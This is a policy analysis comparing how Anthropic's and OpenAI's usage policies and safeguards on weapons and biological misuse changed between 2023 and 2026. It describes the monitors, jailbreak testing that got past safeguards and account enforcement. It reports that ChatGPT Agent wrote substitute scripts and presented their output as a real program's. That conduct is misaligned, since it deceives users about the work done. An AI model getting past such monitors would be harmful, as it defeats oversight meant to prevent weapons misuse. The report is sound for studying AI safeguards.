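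Some coverage presented Anthropic's existing weapons ban as new. Feedbagel's headline, *Anthropic Updates Claude AI Usage Policy to Ban Weapon Development*, describes a rule Anthropic had had since 2023. *Anthropic tightens Claude usage policy, bans CBRN and high‑yield explosive assistance* (2025) also presents the CBRN ban as new in its title, although its summary quotes the older and broader rule.

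Anthropic may have left the weapons changes out of its post because its staff saw them as the old rule in more detail. The company had promised a summary of "some of the changes", linked to the full text and given customers a month before it took effect. This explanation is less convincing given how the same post treated law enforcement. Anthropic had reworded that rule too, and it told readers that the update "does not change what is allowed or prohibited". It gave no such assurance about weapons, and could not accurately have done so, because lawful advertising had become permissible and some work with precursors had not. A gun shop that had avoided Claude because of the old rule could learn that the rule was gone only by comparing the two policies, as The Verge did.

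### The reasons Anthropic gave in 2026

Anthropic announced the current policy on 8 October 2026, five weeks before it took effect, and this time the company mentioned weapons. In its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), it wrote that most of the changes were "intended to clarify existing rules" and that the new version drew on misuse it had seen over the past year in influence operations, surveillance and weapons development. According to IT之家's *Anthropic修订使用政策，首次禁止用户虐待Claude AI模型* (2026), a Chinese news item that relays a report by The Verge, Anthropic had found several attempts to use Claude to develop guidance or control software for weapons.

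Those attempts explain items 2 and 3 of the new clause well, on weapons software and on arming drones, but not item 6, on biological and chemical agents, which has nothing to do with guidance or control. Outside readers also paid more attention to software. *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German guide for teams that build products on Claude, includes a table of changes. Its row on weapons lists targeting, fire control and drones but omits the biological item.

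Anthropic's other reason was that Claude now works for longer and more independently than it did a year earlier. This helps to explain why the 2026 clause also bans operating, acquiring and deploying weapons. When Claude only gave advice, a ban on designing and producing weapons covered most of what it could contribute. A model that carries out tasks through other software can also run a targeting program or place an order with a supplier. Cornelißen points out that, under the new policy, whoever builds or runs such a system must ensure that its actions comply, and cannot excuse a violation by saying the system acted on its own.

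Cornelißen also explains that a clarification can matter to a business because, once a rule is explicit, the business's clients or legal department can hold it to that rule. This applies equally to the 2025 and 2026 items. For example, a university lawyer who would never have thought of a laboratory reagent as a "dangerous material" will notice the word "precursors".

### Force, explosives and nuclear technology

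The general item at the top of the clause is now broader. From 2023 to 2025 it covered systems designed to harm or kill people. It now covers systems designed to deliver "lethal or destructive force", which includes devices that wreck buildings or machines even if no person is at risk.

The same item also becomes more precise about military equipment. It refers to the "weapons functionalities" of weapons systems, which suggests that Anthropic does not mean to forbid work on their other parts. On this reading, a shipyard could ask Claude about a warship's plumbing, which was less certain under the 2024 sentence banning the modification of weapons. A new sentence near the top of the policy supports this reading, stating that the prohibitions "do not categorically prohibit use by any particular industry or line of business". But it also requires the customer to comply with the policy, so it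 does not settle whether a particular act is allowed.

In 2025 the item on the worst weapons covered only "high-yield" explosives, a term that Anthropic did not define. In 2026 the company changed the wording to "explosive or improvised explosive devices", which covers devices of any size. The general item already banned small bombs that were designed to hurt people, so the change adds a ban on explosive devices whatever their purpose. The 2025 item covered only synthesising and developing, and the 2026 item also covers acquiring, testing, operating, deploying and planning to deploy.

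The nuclear part of the clause also grew. The 2026 item includes developing "weapons-critical technology", with the production of fissile material, enrichment and device design as examples. Enrichment also serves civilian power stations, so a company that makes reactor fuel has some reason to ask whether the clause covers its work. Anthropic gave its customers this more detailed rule in the same year that it dropped nuclear weapons from its voluntary safety framework.

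### Pathogen research without a weapons purpose

Item 6 is the 2026 change with the greatest consequences for biologists. In 2025 Anthropic mentioned modifications that defeat detection or medical countermeasures only as part of developing a weapon. In 2026 it gave them their own item and added other properties. Customers may not use Claude to modify, design or test biological or chemical agents in order to "adjust or optimize" their lethality, transmissibility, virulence, persistence in the environment, or resistance to detection or countermeasures. The item does not mention weapons or require that the customer intend harm.

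Item 6 requires that the purpose be to change one of the listed properties, but a researcher can have that purpose for peaceful reasons. To "adjust" virulence can mean to lower it, and scientists make some vaccines by weakening a virus until it provokes immunity without causing disease. A chemist who alters a pesticide so that it breaks down faster in soil is adjusting its persistence in the environment. Taken literally, item 6 forbids Claude's help with both.

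Someone defending the clause could argue from its heading, "Do Not Develop or Design Weapons", that everything beneath it concerns weapons. Arms control specialists also use "agent" to mean a substance usable as a weapon, which would exclude most pesticides. And Anthropic wrote that most of the updates clarify existing rules, which would be an odd description of a new ban on part of vaccine research.

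The wording of the rest of the policy weakens that defence. Item 5 already bans designing, producing and testing biological and chemical weapons, so item 6 would add almost nothing if it applied only to weapons. This is not conclusive, because items 1 and 5 also overlap heavily. The policy's treatment of other dual-use work is better evidence. The section on computer intrusion ends with a statement that it "does not prohibit security research" carried out with authorisation, and refers customers to a programme for adjusted access. The section on surveillance lists permitted uses, including journalism and fraud detection. The section on weapons has no such passage. Because Anthropic explicitly protected legitimate work in two neighbouring sections, it is harder to assume that the weapons section contains an implied exemption for biologists.

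There is also a reasonable argument for banning the technique whatever its purpose. Anthropic can see the conversation but not the laboratory. Someone who wants a more contagious virus for an attack will describe the work as vaccine research, and may ask the same questions a vaccine researcher would. A ban on the technique is harder to evade by lying than a rule that depends on purpose, but it puts honest researchers in breach unless the company exempts them some other way.

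The policy itself allows exemptions only for governments. Anthropic may sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that adapt the restrictions to their public mission and legal powers, if it judges the safeguards adequate. The same sentence was in the 2024 policy but not the 2023 one. A state biodefence laboratory can therefore negotiate its own terms on item 6. The policy has no equivalent provision for universities or drug companies, although they can apply for verified access.

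### Four requests under three texts

The table compares how each version would treat four customers with ordinary or suspect requests. It uses the most literal plausible reading of each version, which may be stricter than Anthropic's own.

| Request | 2024 text | 2025 text | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mining firm plans a blast | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden as written, probably by accident |
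| A lawful gun dealer writes an advert | Forbidden for guns meant for use against people | Allowed | Allowed |
| A buyer of weapons seeks to avoid an export licence | Forbidden if illegal, under the general ban on illegal activity | Forbidden by name | Forbidden by name, for the seller as well |
| A vaccine team studies how a virus escapes immunity | Allowed, unless "dangerous materials" includes all pathogens | Allowed | Partly forbidden as written |

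The 2024 wording of Anthropic's weapons clause does not cover a mining firm that buys its explosives and wants help with the timing and layout of a blast. The firm is neither producing nor modifying explosives, and its blast design is meant to break rock, so it does not meet the clause's condition about human life. In 2025 Anthropic added a ban on synthesising or developing high-yield explosives, which affects firms that make their own explosives but not those that buy them.

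The 2026 text protects the firm less. Item 5 bans using Claude to "plan the deployment of" explosive devices, which is what a blast plan does. The heading about weapons and the sentence about industries offer the firm some protection, and Anthropic seems very unlikely to close a quarry's account over the request. But the firm now has to rely on Anthropic's judgment, whereas in 2025 it could rely on the policy's wording. Anthropic could have avoided the problem by repeating item 1's condition in item 5, although that condition refers to "destructive force" and so fits quarries poorly.

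**The gun dealer** was in breach in 2024 because an advert markets a weapon. A dealer who sold only hunting rifles could argue that the rifles were not designed to harm people, but one who sold handguns for self-defence could not. From September 2025 the weapons clause covered neither dealer. The 2026 text bans only illegal sales and transfers, so the dealer stays within the rules by complying with gun laws, which vary by country. An advert offering to skip a compulsory background check would break the 2026 weapons clause, and would have broken the general ban on illegal activity in 2025. The dealer is the only one of the four customers whom the revisions plainly helped.

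A buyer might ask how to get weapons from abroad without an export licence. The weapons sentence in Anthropic's 2024 policy did not mention acquiring weapons, so Anthropic would have had to rely on the neighbouring ban on illegal activity or the heading's reference to exchange. Either was enough if the plan was illegal, but the policy gave Anthropic little basis for objecting if the buyer had found a lawful gap in the rules. The 2025 text covered circumventing controls, whether or not doing so was illegal. The 2026 text names export controls and adds the transfer of weapons, so it also covers a seller or broker who asks the same question.

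The 2026 revision also removed precursors from the item on circumventing controls, which in 2025 had applied to weapons "or their precursors". Anthropic moved them to item 5, which bans acquiring precursors of CBRN weapons and explosive devices whether or not the buyer evades any control. A person who tries to get a controlled chemical without a licence therefore still breaks the policy, and, read literally, item 5 also bans a laboratory from ordering the same chemical with a licence.

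Asking whether a purchase needs a licence does not violate any of the three texts. Exporters ask this to comply, and the 2025 and 2026 items apply only to someone trying to evade a licence requirement.

**The vaccine team** could be restricted most by the latest version, depending on which part of its work it brings to Claude. Analysing published data on variants that already circulate is within the rules under all three texts, because it does not involve modifying, designing or testing an agent. Testing existing variants against a vaccine does involve testing an agent, but it is probably still within the rules, because the team is measuring resistance and item 6 forbids testing in order to adjust or optimise it.

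The 2026 text becomes a problem when the team alters the virus itself to learn which changes would let it escape a vaccine. Researchers may do this to prepare a better vaccine before such a variant appears in nature. The 2025 text did not prohibit this work, because Anthropic tied such modifications to weapons development. Under the 2026 text, the team is modifying a biological agent to adjust its resistance to a medical countermeasure, which matches item 6 almost word for word.

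Such work is controversial among scientists, and Anthropic may well want to keep Claude out of it until it knows who is asking. If so, item 6 is a deliberate, substantive change, and the company did not prepare biologists for it by describing the update as mostly clarification. If Anthropic meant only to ban weapons work, it wrote the item too broadly. Teams that join the company's Life Sciences Verification Program can obtain what the policy calls "adjusted safeguards", but the paragraph that introduces the programme does not exempt them from item 6.

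## ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5: new rules outside the usage policy

In the summer of 2025 OpenAI, much like Anthropic, prepared stronger biological safeguards before it had proof that it needed them, switched them on for a new model and left its usage policy unchanged. It also wrote new rules, some of which could lead to a customer losing access to its models. It published these rules in technical reports and developer instructions, where few ordinary users would look.

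### From forecast to classification

In its June post on preparing for future capabilities in biology, OpenAI said it was unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. It had already added early versions of these safeguards to o3, which it still placed below High capability. The company acknowledged that its assessments depend on hard-to-test assumptions about how people would make a weapon. In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), an OpenAI executive said the company needed "near perfection", with human reviewers quickly catching whatever the automated systems missed.

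ChatGPT Agent, released on 17 July, searches many web pages to answer a question, operates a web browser and runs code. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI said it would treat the product as High capability, while admitting that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model had reached that level. OpenAI reasoned that its earlier models were already close to the threshold and each new one was slightly better, so a company that waited for one large jump might not notice when a model crossed it.

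Some news coverage missed this distinction. Fortune (2025) reported that the High label meant the model "can provide meaningful assistance" to novices. That is how OpenAI defines the threshold, but OpenAI had not found that the model met it. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* more accurately reported that the product "might" give such help.

### What the tests found

OpenAI focused its testing on biology because it considered biological threats potentially more severe, and it used the results as an indicator for chemistry too. The table covers its main question-based tests of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5's reasoning model. The GPT-5 results come from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

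| Test | Design | ChatGPT Agent | GPT-5's reasoning model | Human scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 350 questions with images, kept out of training | Above the human score, but no better than earlier models | Above the human score | 40% on the July version, 22.1% on a harder August version |
| Repairing published protocols | 108 open questions about deliberate errors | Best score of any model, but below the human median | Below the human median | Median of 19 PhD scientists: 42% |
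| Unwritten laboratory knowledge | Multiple-choice questions that only insiders should be able to answer | Between 63% and 80% | Between 63% and 80%, behind o3 | 63% for a PhD scientist at the 80th percentile, 80% for the experts' consensus |
| Repairing unpublished procedures | 156 questions on 52 procedures from scientists' own laboratories | Test introduced later | One point above o3 | 36.4% for a PhD scientist at the 80th percentile |

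These results don't settle the question about novices. They compare models with scientists who hold doctorates, and a model that does worse than those scientists could still greatly help a beginner. But answering questions about a failed experiment is easier than running an experiment.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found ChatGPT Agent about equal to o3 except on tasks that depend on finding and combining sources, where it was better. The agent correctly answered four of ten advanced questions of this kind, chosen from those o3 usually got wrong, while o3 averaged 1.5 over ten runs. That choice of questions exaggerates the agent's overall lead. Two SecureBio virologists also spent about ten hours probing the agent. They found it could handle a long request in one go, from background reading to practical advice, and they thought this gave a malicious user a clearer path to harm. But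 it was unreliable in other ways. When it could not install a biological design program, it wrote substitute scripts and presented their output as the program's.

Seven outside specialists in biosafety and biosecurity each spent three to five hours with a version that rarely refuses, and rated its success on the tasks they tried at about 7.7 out of 10. They expected it to help graduate students with laboratory experience the most. Some of its mistakes could waste months of work and thousands of dollars even for a semi-experienced person, so their main worry was a resourceful, persistent novice.

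OpenAI ran a trial in which novices used the product with its safeguards on. People with technical training outside biology took two 60-minute quizzes, one about a toxin and the other about a bacterial agent, and could use ChatGPT Agent for only one of them. On the toxin quiz, they averaged 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it. On the bacterial agent quiz, they averaged 37.8% without it and 36.9% with it. The trial was designed to detect a large effect and found none, but it could have missed a moderate one. Anthropic's participants had up to two days and a model without safeguards. OpenAI's trial therefore tested whether the safeguards worked, and it provides little evidence about whether the underlying model had reached the threshold.

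### The same label for GPT-5

GPT-5, released on 7 August, is a group of models behind one interface. A fast model answers most questions, and a router sends harder ones to a slower reasoning model. OpenAI treated the reasoning model as High capability and applied the accompanying safeguards to it and its smaller version, though it still had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. For ChatGPT Agent it had cited gradual improvement, but for GPT-5 its main aim was "to ensure organizational readiness" for later updates that might be more capable.

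SecureBio's results suggest why OpenAI no longer relied on improvement over earlier models. On its virology test, GPT-5's reasoning model scored 41.4%, o3 scored 42.0%, and human experts scored 22.6%. On a test about dangerous human pathogens, GPT-5 scored 53.7%, o3 58.3%, and the experts 30.8%. GPT-5 scored higher than o3 on the advanced biology test, 47.6% to 44.1%, but the difference was about as large as the variation between runs.

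OpenAI had released o3 as below High capability, so these scores gave it no reason to classify GPT-5 as High. o3 may have been closer to the threshold than its label suggested. Or by August the High label may have reflected how OpenAI wanted to run its safeguards more than any finding about the model. OpenAI's safety framework allows this because it leaves the classification to the Safety Advisory Group's judgment. Either way, customers got the new restrictions with a model that was about as good at biology as the one it replaced.

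### The usage policy between January and October

OpenAI kept its January usage policy in place until 29 October 2025, so that text covered ChatGPT Agent for its first 104 days and GPT-5 for its first 83. The changelog at the end of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, lists no revision between those dates. A copy that ConductAtlas archived in July 2026 shows the same gap, so OpenAI did not create the gap by deleting entries in its latest revision. The changelog may be incomplete, but it recorded even "small copy and ordering edits" in 2021.

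In the ChatGPT Agent system card, OpenAI told users that its existing Usage Policies bound them, as they did on all its services. OpenAI also wrote that it had "developed new policies or refined existing policies" for the agent, for instance against gambling or buying regulated goods on a user's behalf, but these are instructions about what the model should refuse. The use of the word "policies" for these instructions may explain the belief that the usage policy changed with ChatGPT Agent.

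The rules that OpenAI did change or add that summer differ in how far they bind a customer.

| Rule | Where OpenAI published it | Is the customer bound? |
|---|---|---|
| Categories of biological content | Summary in both system cards | No; they instruct the models and monitors |
| Two-stage monitoring | Both system cards | No, but customers may not bypass it |
| Bans for seeking biological weapons | June post and both system cards | Yes, through the usage policy |
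| Identifiers for end users | GPT-5 system card and developer documentation | Recommended, but refusing after repeated flags can cost a developer its access |
| Warnings, then loss of access | Developer documentation | The developer has no duty to perform, but bears the consequence |
| Identity or payment details | GPT-5 system card | Yes, as a condition of access where OpenAI asks for them |

### What the models must not explain

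OpenAI sorted content related to biological threats into categories and used them to train its models, to direct its monitors and to find accounts for review. Both system cards summarise the most important ones:

- **Biological weaponization** is help that OpenAI associates with real weapons work and considers unlikely to have a legitimate use, such as getting around the safety screening of DNA orders.
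- **High-risk dual-use biology** is help that would meaningfully enable someone to design, modify, grow, stabilise or deploy a self-replicating biological agent. OpenAI acknowledges that this includes work on vaccines and drugs.
- **Low-risk dual-use biology** is general explanation that would not directly enable anyone to do laboratory work.

OpenAI trained its models to refuse all weaponization requests and never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics. The models may still give general explanations.

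The restriction on high-risk dual-use biology affects researchers the most. A vaccine scientist who asks how to modify a virus breaks no rule in OpenAI's contract, at least with the first request, but OpenAI instructs the model to leave out the details. Anthropic later wrote a similar restriction into its 2026 usage policy, which makes the customer responsible for complying.

The published definition covers only biological agents that reproduce themselves, so it leaves out toxins and chemical weapons, although OpenAI's High threshold also covers chemical threats. Help with those would have to fall under weaponization or under the models' general training against illegal and violent requests. Customers cannot check the exact boundaries because OpenAI has not published the full text. It gave that text to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, to check for weaknesses.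 OpenAI acknowledged that experts disagree about where dual-use work becomes dangerous, and wrote that it preferred to block too much.

### Safe completions

OpenAI also changed how it trains models to handle borderline requests. It had trained earlier models either to answer fully or to refuse, depending on whether its rules allowed the prompt. This works when someone openly asks for something harmful, but it works badly when the purpose is unclear, since a student and an attacker can ask the same question about growing a virus. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a method it calls safe completions, which teaches the model to give the most helpful answer that stays within the safety rules. The model no longer has to guess what the user intends, because the rules apply to its answer rather than the prompt.

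If a user asks why a virus culture keeps failing, a model trained this way might explain the usual causes in general terms but leave out the quantities and steps that would fix it. OpenAI had already taken a similar approach to biology in June, when it promised "high-level insights" on dual-use questions without enough detail for a novice to misuse. It trained ChatGPT Agent to the same standard. Safe completions made this the general approach for all the GPT-5 models, including the fast one.

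In a post on the method, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 was safer and more helpful than o3. The gain in biology was modest. Specialists tried to get harmful biological answers from both models without knowing which was which, and judged GPT-5's answers safer in 60% of comparisons, plus or minus about seven points. In another exercise, testers tried to extract complete answers to ten sets of questions about biological weapons. The two models disclosed similar amounts, though o3 often gave slightly more.

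Like a ban on particular techniques, a limit on detail is hard to evade by lying about one's purpose, but it also denies detailed answers to honest researchers. The usage policy depends on purpose because it forbids developing weapons. A would-be attacker who asks only general questions breaks the policy but may still get answers.

A user might also collect individually harmless pieces of information over many conversations and combine them. OpenAI judged this risk low, citing its trial with novices. The trial is weak support because it tested ChatGPT Agent, not GPT-5, and allowed an hour for each quiz, whereas OpenAI's own threat analysis assumes that an attacker would need weeks or months.

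### Monitors and accounts

Automated checks cover every conversation with ChatGPT Agent or GPT-5's reasoning models, including the user's messages, the model's use of outside tools and the final answer. A fast classifier first flags content about biology. For flagged content, a reasoning model then determines which category the response belongs to and whether the user may see it.

OpenAI reported that the fast classifier caught 96% of biological content. The reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of the content it should have stopped, far from "near perfection", and about 35% of what it flagged was acceptable. But OpenAI built this test from difficult examples, including jailbreaks that had got past an earlier version, so the monitor probably misses less in ordinary use. The model is also trained not to produce harmful content. On hard prompts written by testers with relevant doctorates, GPT-5's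 reasoning model gave a safe response 92.1% of the time without the monitors, up from 82.9% for o3.

Outside testers still found ways around the safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks on ChatGPT Agent before its release, and OpenAI patched them. For GPT-5, 19 people with doctorates in biology spent about 380 hours attacking the version for developers and reported 46 possible jailbreaks. OpenAI thought that only three had produced information of practical use for a weapon, and that its monitor would have blocked all three. The institute also found one jailbreak that got past every layer of GPT-5's safeguards, which OpenAI was still patching when it published the system card. OpenAI argued that anyone developing such an attack would have triggered many flags and lost their account.

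That defence depends on account-level enforcement. OpenAI scans conversations for possible violations of its usage policy, has biological threat specialists review suspicious ones, and bans people who try to create a biological threat. It also tries to recognise banned users who return under another account, and may notify the police in extreme cases. To test this process, it put two days of its testers' traffic through the normal review, and staff banned every active tester. However, the testers were attacking openly and repeatedly, and a cautious user would be harder to spot. The rule such a user would break was the same in August 2025 as in February, but the chance that OpenAI would notice had changed.

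### What OpenAI asks of developers

GPT-5 was the first High-capability model that OpenAI offered through its API, the interface that lets developers build a model into their own products. For API access, OpenAI's contract is with the developer, but a dangerous request may come from one of the developer's users, whom OpenAI does not know. To tell these users apart, OpenAI introduced the safety identifier, a code that developers attach to each request to show which user sent it. According to an OpenAI help page, the code replaced an older field with the same purpose.

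OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a page of its developer documentation, describes the consequences. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk. If an organisation's requests repeatedly reach the high levels, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning by email. If the requests continue, usually for seven days, OpenAI ends the organisation's access to GPT-5. If the developer uses identifiers for individual users, OpenAI can hold back one user's answers until it has checked them, or block that user completely.

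OpenAI calls the identifiers "recommended but not required" in its documentation. But in the GPT-5 system card, it said that after repeated requests for harmful biological information it would recommend the identifiers, and might revoke a developer's access if the developer declined to use them. A small company that does nothing wrong itself can therefore lose the model because of one user's questions, and the identifier is its main protection against that.

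Many end users have never agreed to anything with OpenAI. If OpenAI blocks an end user through an identifier, it currently cannot reverse the block for that person, and it expects the developer to stop them from opening a new account. OpenAI's current usage policy, however, promises an appeal to anyone who thinks the company has enforced the policy wrongly.

OpenAI also applied the checks to customers whose contracts forbid it to keep their data. It screens their conversations for biological and chemical risk without storing them, and can act on what it finds. None of these procedures appears in the usage policy, although developers have more reason to worry about them than about most of the policy's rules.

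### The models without monitors

A few days before GPT-5, OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models that anyone can download and run on their own computers. OpenAI judged them below High capability. According to the gpt-oss model card, OpenAI trained a version of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology, because others could do the same after the release, and that version was still below the High threshold.

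The usage policy that came with gpt-oss is a few lines long and does not mention weapons. In it, OpenAI says it hopes people will use the models responsibly and requires them to obey the law. Using gpt-oss to make a biological weapon would still violate the policy because it is illegal. But the vaccine scientist who gets a vague answer from GPT-5 faces no similar restriction with gpt-oss, apart from whatever the models learned in training. Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, notes that people can also alter a model to remove its refusals.

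OpenAI cannot monitor conversations or close accounts when its models run on other people's computers, so a longer list of forbidden uses would have added little. It relied almost entirely on its judgment that the models were not dangerous enough to need monitoring. OpenAI could correct a mistake with GPT-5 within days, but it could not undo an error in this judgment because it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

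### Criticism and replies

In *Risky Business*, NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, called OpenAI's approach to ChatGPT Agent industry-leading. It praised the company for classifying the model without waiting for definitive evidence and for publishing so much about its tests.

A July 2025 commentary, *ChatGPT Agent: evals and safeguards*, was more critical. Its author could not tell whether OpenAI was claiming to have met the High standard for security, which its framework requires for a High-capability model, and thought the standard was too vague for outsiders to disprove such a claim. The ChatGPT Agent system card lists the kinds of protection OpenAI uses for model weights but does not state that they meet the standard. The GPT-5 card, published three weeks later, has nearly the same passage, so the criticism applies to both.

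Brent and McKelvey (2025) of RAND, a research institute, argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people supposedly gain only in a laboratory, and that weak benchmarks add to a false sense of security. They cite a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. If they are right, a model's failure to match experienced scientists on laboratory questions is poor reassurance, and OpenAI may have been late to apply the High label. But one case involving explosives does not prove that biology is equally easy, and OpenAI did not rely on those tests to clear either model.

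The most serious criticism came in July 2026, when, according to Pearl, the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons in the summer of 2025, and that it had answered some of them at a level a high-school student could follow. Experts who later reviewed the exchanges judged some of the answers dangerously accurate. OpenAI replied that most of the requests concerned poisons, that it trains its models to refuse harmful requests, and that it can identify and disrupt attempts to get harmful biological information.

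The reply is relevant because OpenAI had built the new safeguards around living agents, and many poisons fall outside the published definition of high-risk dual-use biology. It does not explain why the older refusal training failed. Pearl's account also leaves unclear which model gave the answers. Some could have come from models without the High safeguards, which would be evidence that the safeguards covered too few models, not that they failed.

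According to The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, the Journal also reported that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating in autumn 2025, and that executives told staff the models should not refuse too often, to avoid blocking health researchers. A lower rating would be plausible, since GPT-5 had scored no better than o3. But OpenAI added a section to its public system card in April 2026, and the card still treated the reasoning model as High. If OpenAI did change the rating internally, customers could not have learned of it from the card.

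Kevin Esvelt, an MIT genetic engineer who has advised both OpenAI and Anthropic, gave reporters examples of his own. In one, described in Dance's New York Times article *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, ChatGPT explained a way to spread a biological payload over a city. OpenAI replied that this example did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm", according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. The reply follows the logic of safe completions, under which a model may discuss an alarming topic if it does not supply useful detail. Esvelt is more worried about chatbots that combine scientific guidance with strategic planning, which a check on the detail in each answer could easily miss.

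### The rules in 2026

OpenAI has kept the High label for newer models. In August 2026 it applied the label to GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, in cybersecurity as well as in biology and chemistry. The April 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 also includes a section on biological and chemical safeguards. The developer checks apply to "GPT-5 and forward", and in August 2026 OpenAI still described safety identifiers as recommended rather than required.

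OpenAI has since used the same system against hacking. If it detects suspicious activity on its cybersecurity models, it may temporarily cut off a developer's whole organisation. If the developer provides user identifiers, OpenAI may instead cut off only the user concerned, after warnings and a human review.

In June 2026 OpenAI explained that after a ChatGPT user makes many potentially risky requests about biology or cybersecurity, it may temporarily run extra checks on everything the user's account sends to certain GPT-5.6 models, whatever the subject. Activity in Codex, its coding tool, can trigger checks in ChatGPT, and vice versa. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, updated in July, adds that a notice about a check does not by itself mean that the user has violated the usage policy.

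What the user does after such a notice may matter more. OpenAI told ChatGPT Agent's users in 2025 that they could not bypass its protective measures, and its usage policy now forbids "circumventing our safeguards." The policy does not define circumvention. Someone who rewords a lawful question after a block to get a fuller answer might be clarifying it or breaking the policy, and OpenAI decides which.

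## OpenAI's October 2025 rewrite of its usage policy

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited customers from harming themselves or others, and gave "develop or use weapons" as one example. On 29 October 2025, OpenAI made weapons a separate item, which bars "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE". For biological weapons, the new item forbids nothing that the old rules allowed. It is broader for conventional weapons, because as written it also covers people who buy them lawfully.

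### The weapons wording since 2023

| In force from | Wording | Place in the policy |
|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | "Activity that has high risk of physical harm"; "military and warfare" | List of disallowed uses |
| 10 January 2024 | "develop or use weapons" | Example under the rule against harming yourself or others |
| 29 January 2025 | Very probably the same | Same |
| 29 October 2025 | "weapons development, procurement, or use, including conventional weapons or CBRNE" | Separate item under "Protect people" |
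| 20 November 2026 | Identical to October 2025 | Same |

The January 2024 revision attracted attention because OpenAI deleted its ban on "military and warfare" uses while still forbidding weapons. According to EEDesignIt's *OpenAI Changes 'Military and Warfare' Usage Ban Wording*, spokesperson Niko Felix said OpenAI wanted universal principles that were "easy to remember and apply", since ordinary users worldwide were now using its tools and could build their own versions of ChatGPT.

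OpenAI revised the policy again on 29 January 2025 to clarify "prohibitions under applicable laws", according to its changelog. This probably refers to the EU's AI Act, whose first bans began to apply four days later. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements* describes those bans, which cover practices such as social scoring and building facial recognition databases. None of them concerns weapons. *On the Efficiency-Safety Dilemma in Large Reasoning Models*, a paper from September 2026, still reproduces the older rule with the four words intact, as does WiredWhite, a company that adapted OpenAI's rules for its own product. The January 2024 wording therefore very likely lasted until October 2025.

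### What the new item forbids

The old rule did not limit the word "weapons", so it already covered conventional, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, as well as bombs. OpenAI read it that way too, since it was banning people who sought biological weapons before the policy named them. Adding "CBRNE" changed only the wording, and it may not have made the rule much clearer to the public, because the policy does not spell out the abbreviation.

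"Procurement" is a harder case because the old example, which covered developing or using weapons, did not quite fit someone who only wanted to obtain one. But according to WiredWhite's copy, the first of OpenAI's older rules required users to obey the law and banned illegal activity, including developing or distributing illegal goods. Trying to buy a pathogen for an attack broke that rule, and arguably the weapons rule too, since getting the material is a step in making the weapon.

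The old rules therefore did not cover lawful weapons purchases, whereas the new item makes no exception for them. The month before, Anthropic had limited its own ban to acquiring weapons illegally. Read literally, OpenAI's item bars a hunter from asking ChatGPT which rifle to buy.

OpenAI has not explained what it meant by "procurement". It might have meant only illegal purchases, or purchases by armed groups and governments. The first reading seems unlikely because the next item on the list already bans "illicit activities, goods, or services", so the word would add nothing. OpenAI may also have been thinking of ChatGPT Agent, which was newly able to place orders on a user's behalf and which OpenAI had instructed not to buy regulated goods. Buying does not seem to be the company's main concern, since *Our commitment to community safety*, its later description of how it enforces its rules,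 shortens the item to "weapons development".

The table compares how the two texts treat five requests, again on a literal reading.

| Request | January 2025 text | October 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Someone seeks a pathogen for an attack | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A hunter asks which rifle to buy | Allowed | Forbidden as written |
| A buyer of weapons seeks a lawful way around an export licence | Probably allowed | Forbidden |
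| A quarry plans a blast | Allowed | Allowed, unless "CBRNE" includes explosives that are not weapons |
| A vaccine team studies how a virus escapes immunity | Allowed | Allowed |

The October rewrite did not change the vaccine team's position, because the team's work is not weapons development under either version of the policy. The team had already lost detailed answers in August, when OpenAI trained GPT-5 to withhold them, and the rewrite neither confirmed nor reversed that restriction.

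### From a principle to a list

The rewrite also stopped presenting weapons development as a way of harming people. Under the wording used before October, an engineer working on a system to shoot down incoming missiles could argue that the work protected people. The new item covers all weapons development whatever its purpose, although the engineer could still point to its heading, "Protect people". The change matters little for biology, where almost nobody can claim a defensive reason to build a weapon. Both texts allow defensive research on pathogens as long as it stops short of making a weapon.

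The old rule was broader in one respect. "Don't use our service to harm yourself or others" was a general principle followed by examples, so it could cover conduct that OpenAI had not thought of. The new policy lists purposes that customers "cannot use our services for." No item on that list clearly covers an amateur who grows a dangerous virus at home out of curiosity, in a country where this is legal, because the amateur is not building a weapon or planning violence. Under the old principle, OpenAI could at least have argued that the experiment endangered others.

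OpenAI could still close the amateur's account. In the new policy's introduction, it reserves the right to withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users "or anyone else". The change therefore affects the reason OpenAI can give the amateur more than what it can do. It could previously have cited the rule, but would now probably have to rely on its own judgment of the risk.

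The consequences for people who seek a biological weapon stayed much the same. OpenAI was already closing their accounts under the January text, and under the October text they risk losing access and facing unspecified "other penalties".

### One list for every product

OpenAI's only stated reason for the rewrite was to "reflect a universal set of policies across OpenAI products and services". Since January 2024 it had divided its rules into three parts (Bai, 2024, *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*). One part applied to everybody, and the other two applied to people building on OpenAI's technology through the API or by making GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that users can share. An archived copy from March 2025 still had the same three parts, according to PPC Land's *Reports of ChatGPT financial advice ban prove unfounded*.

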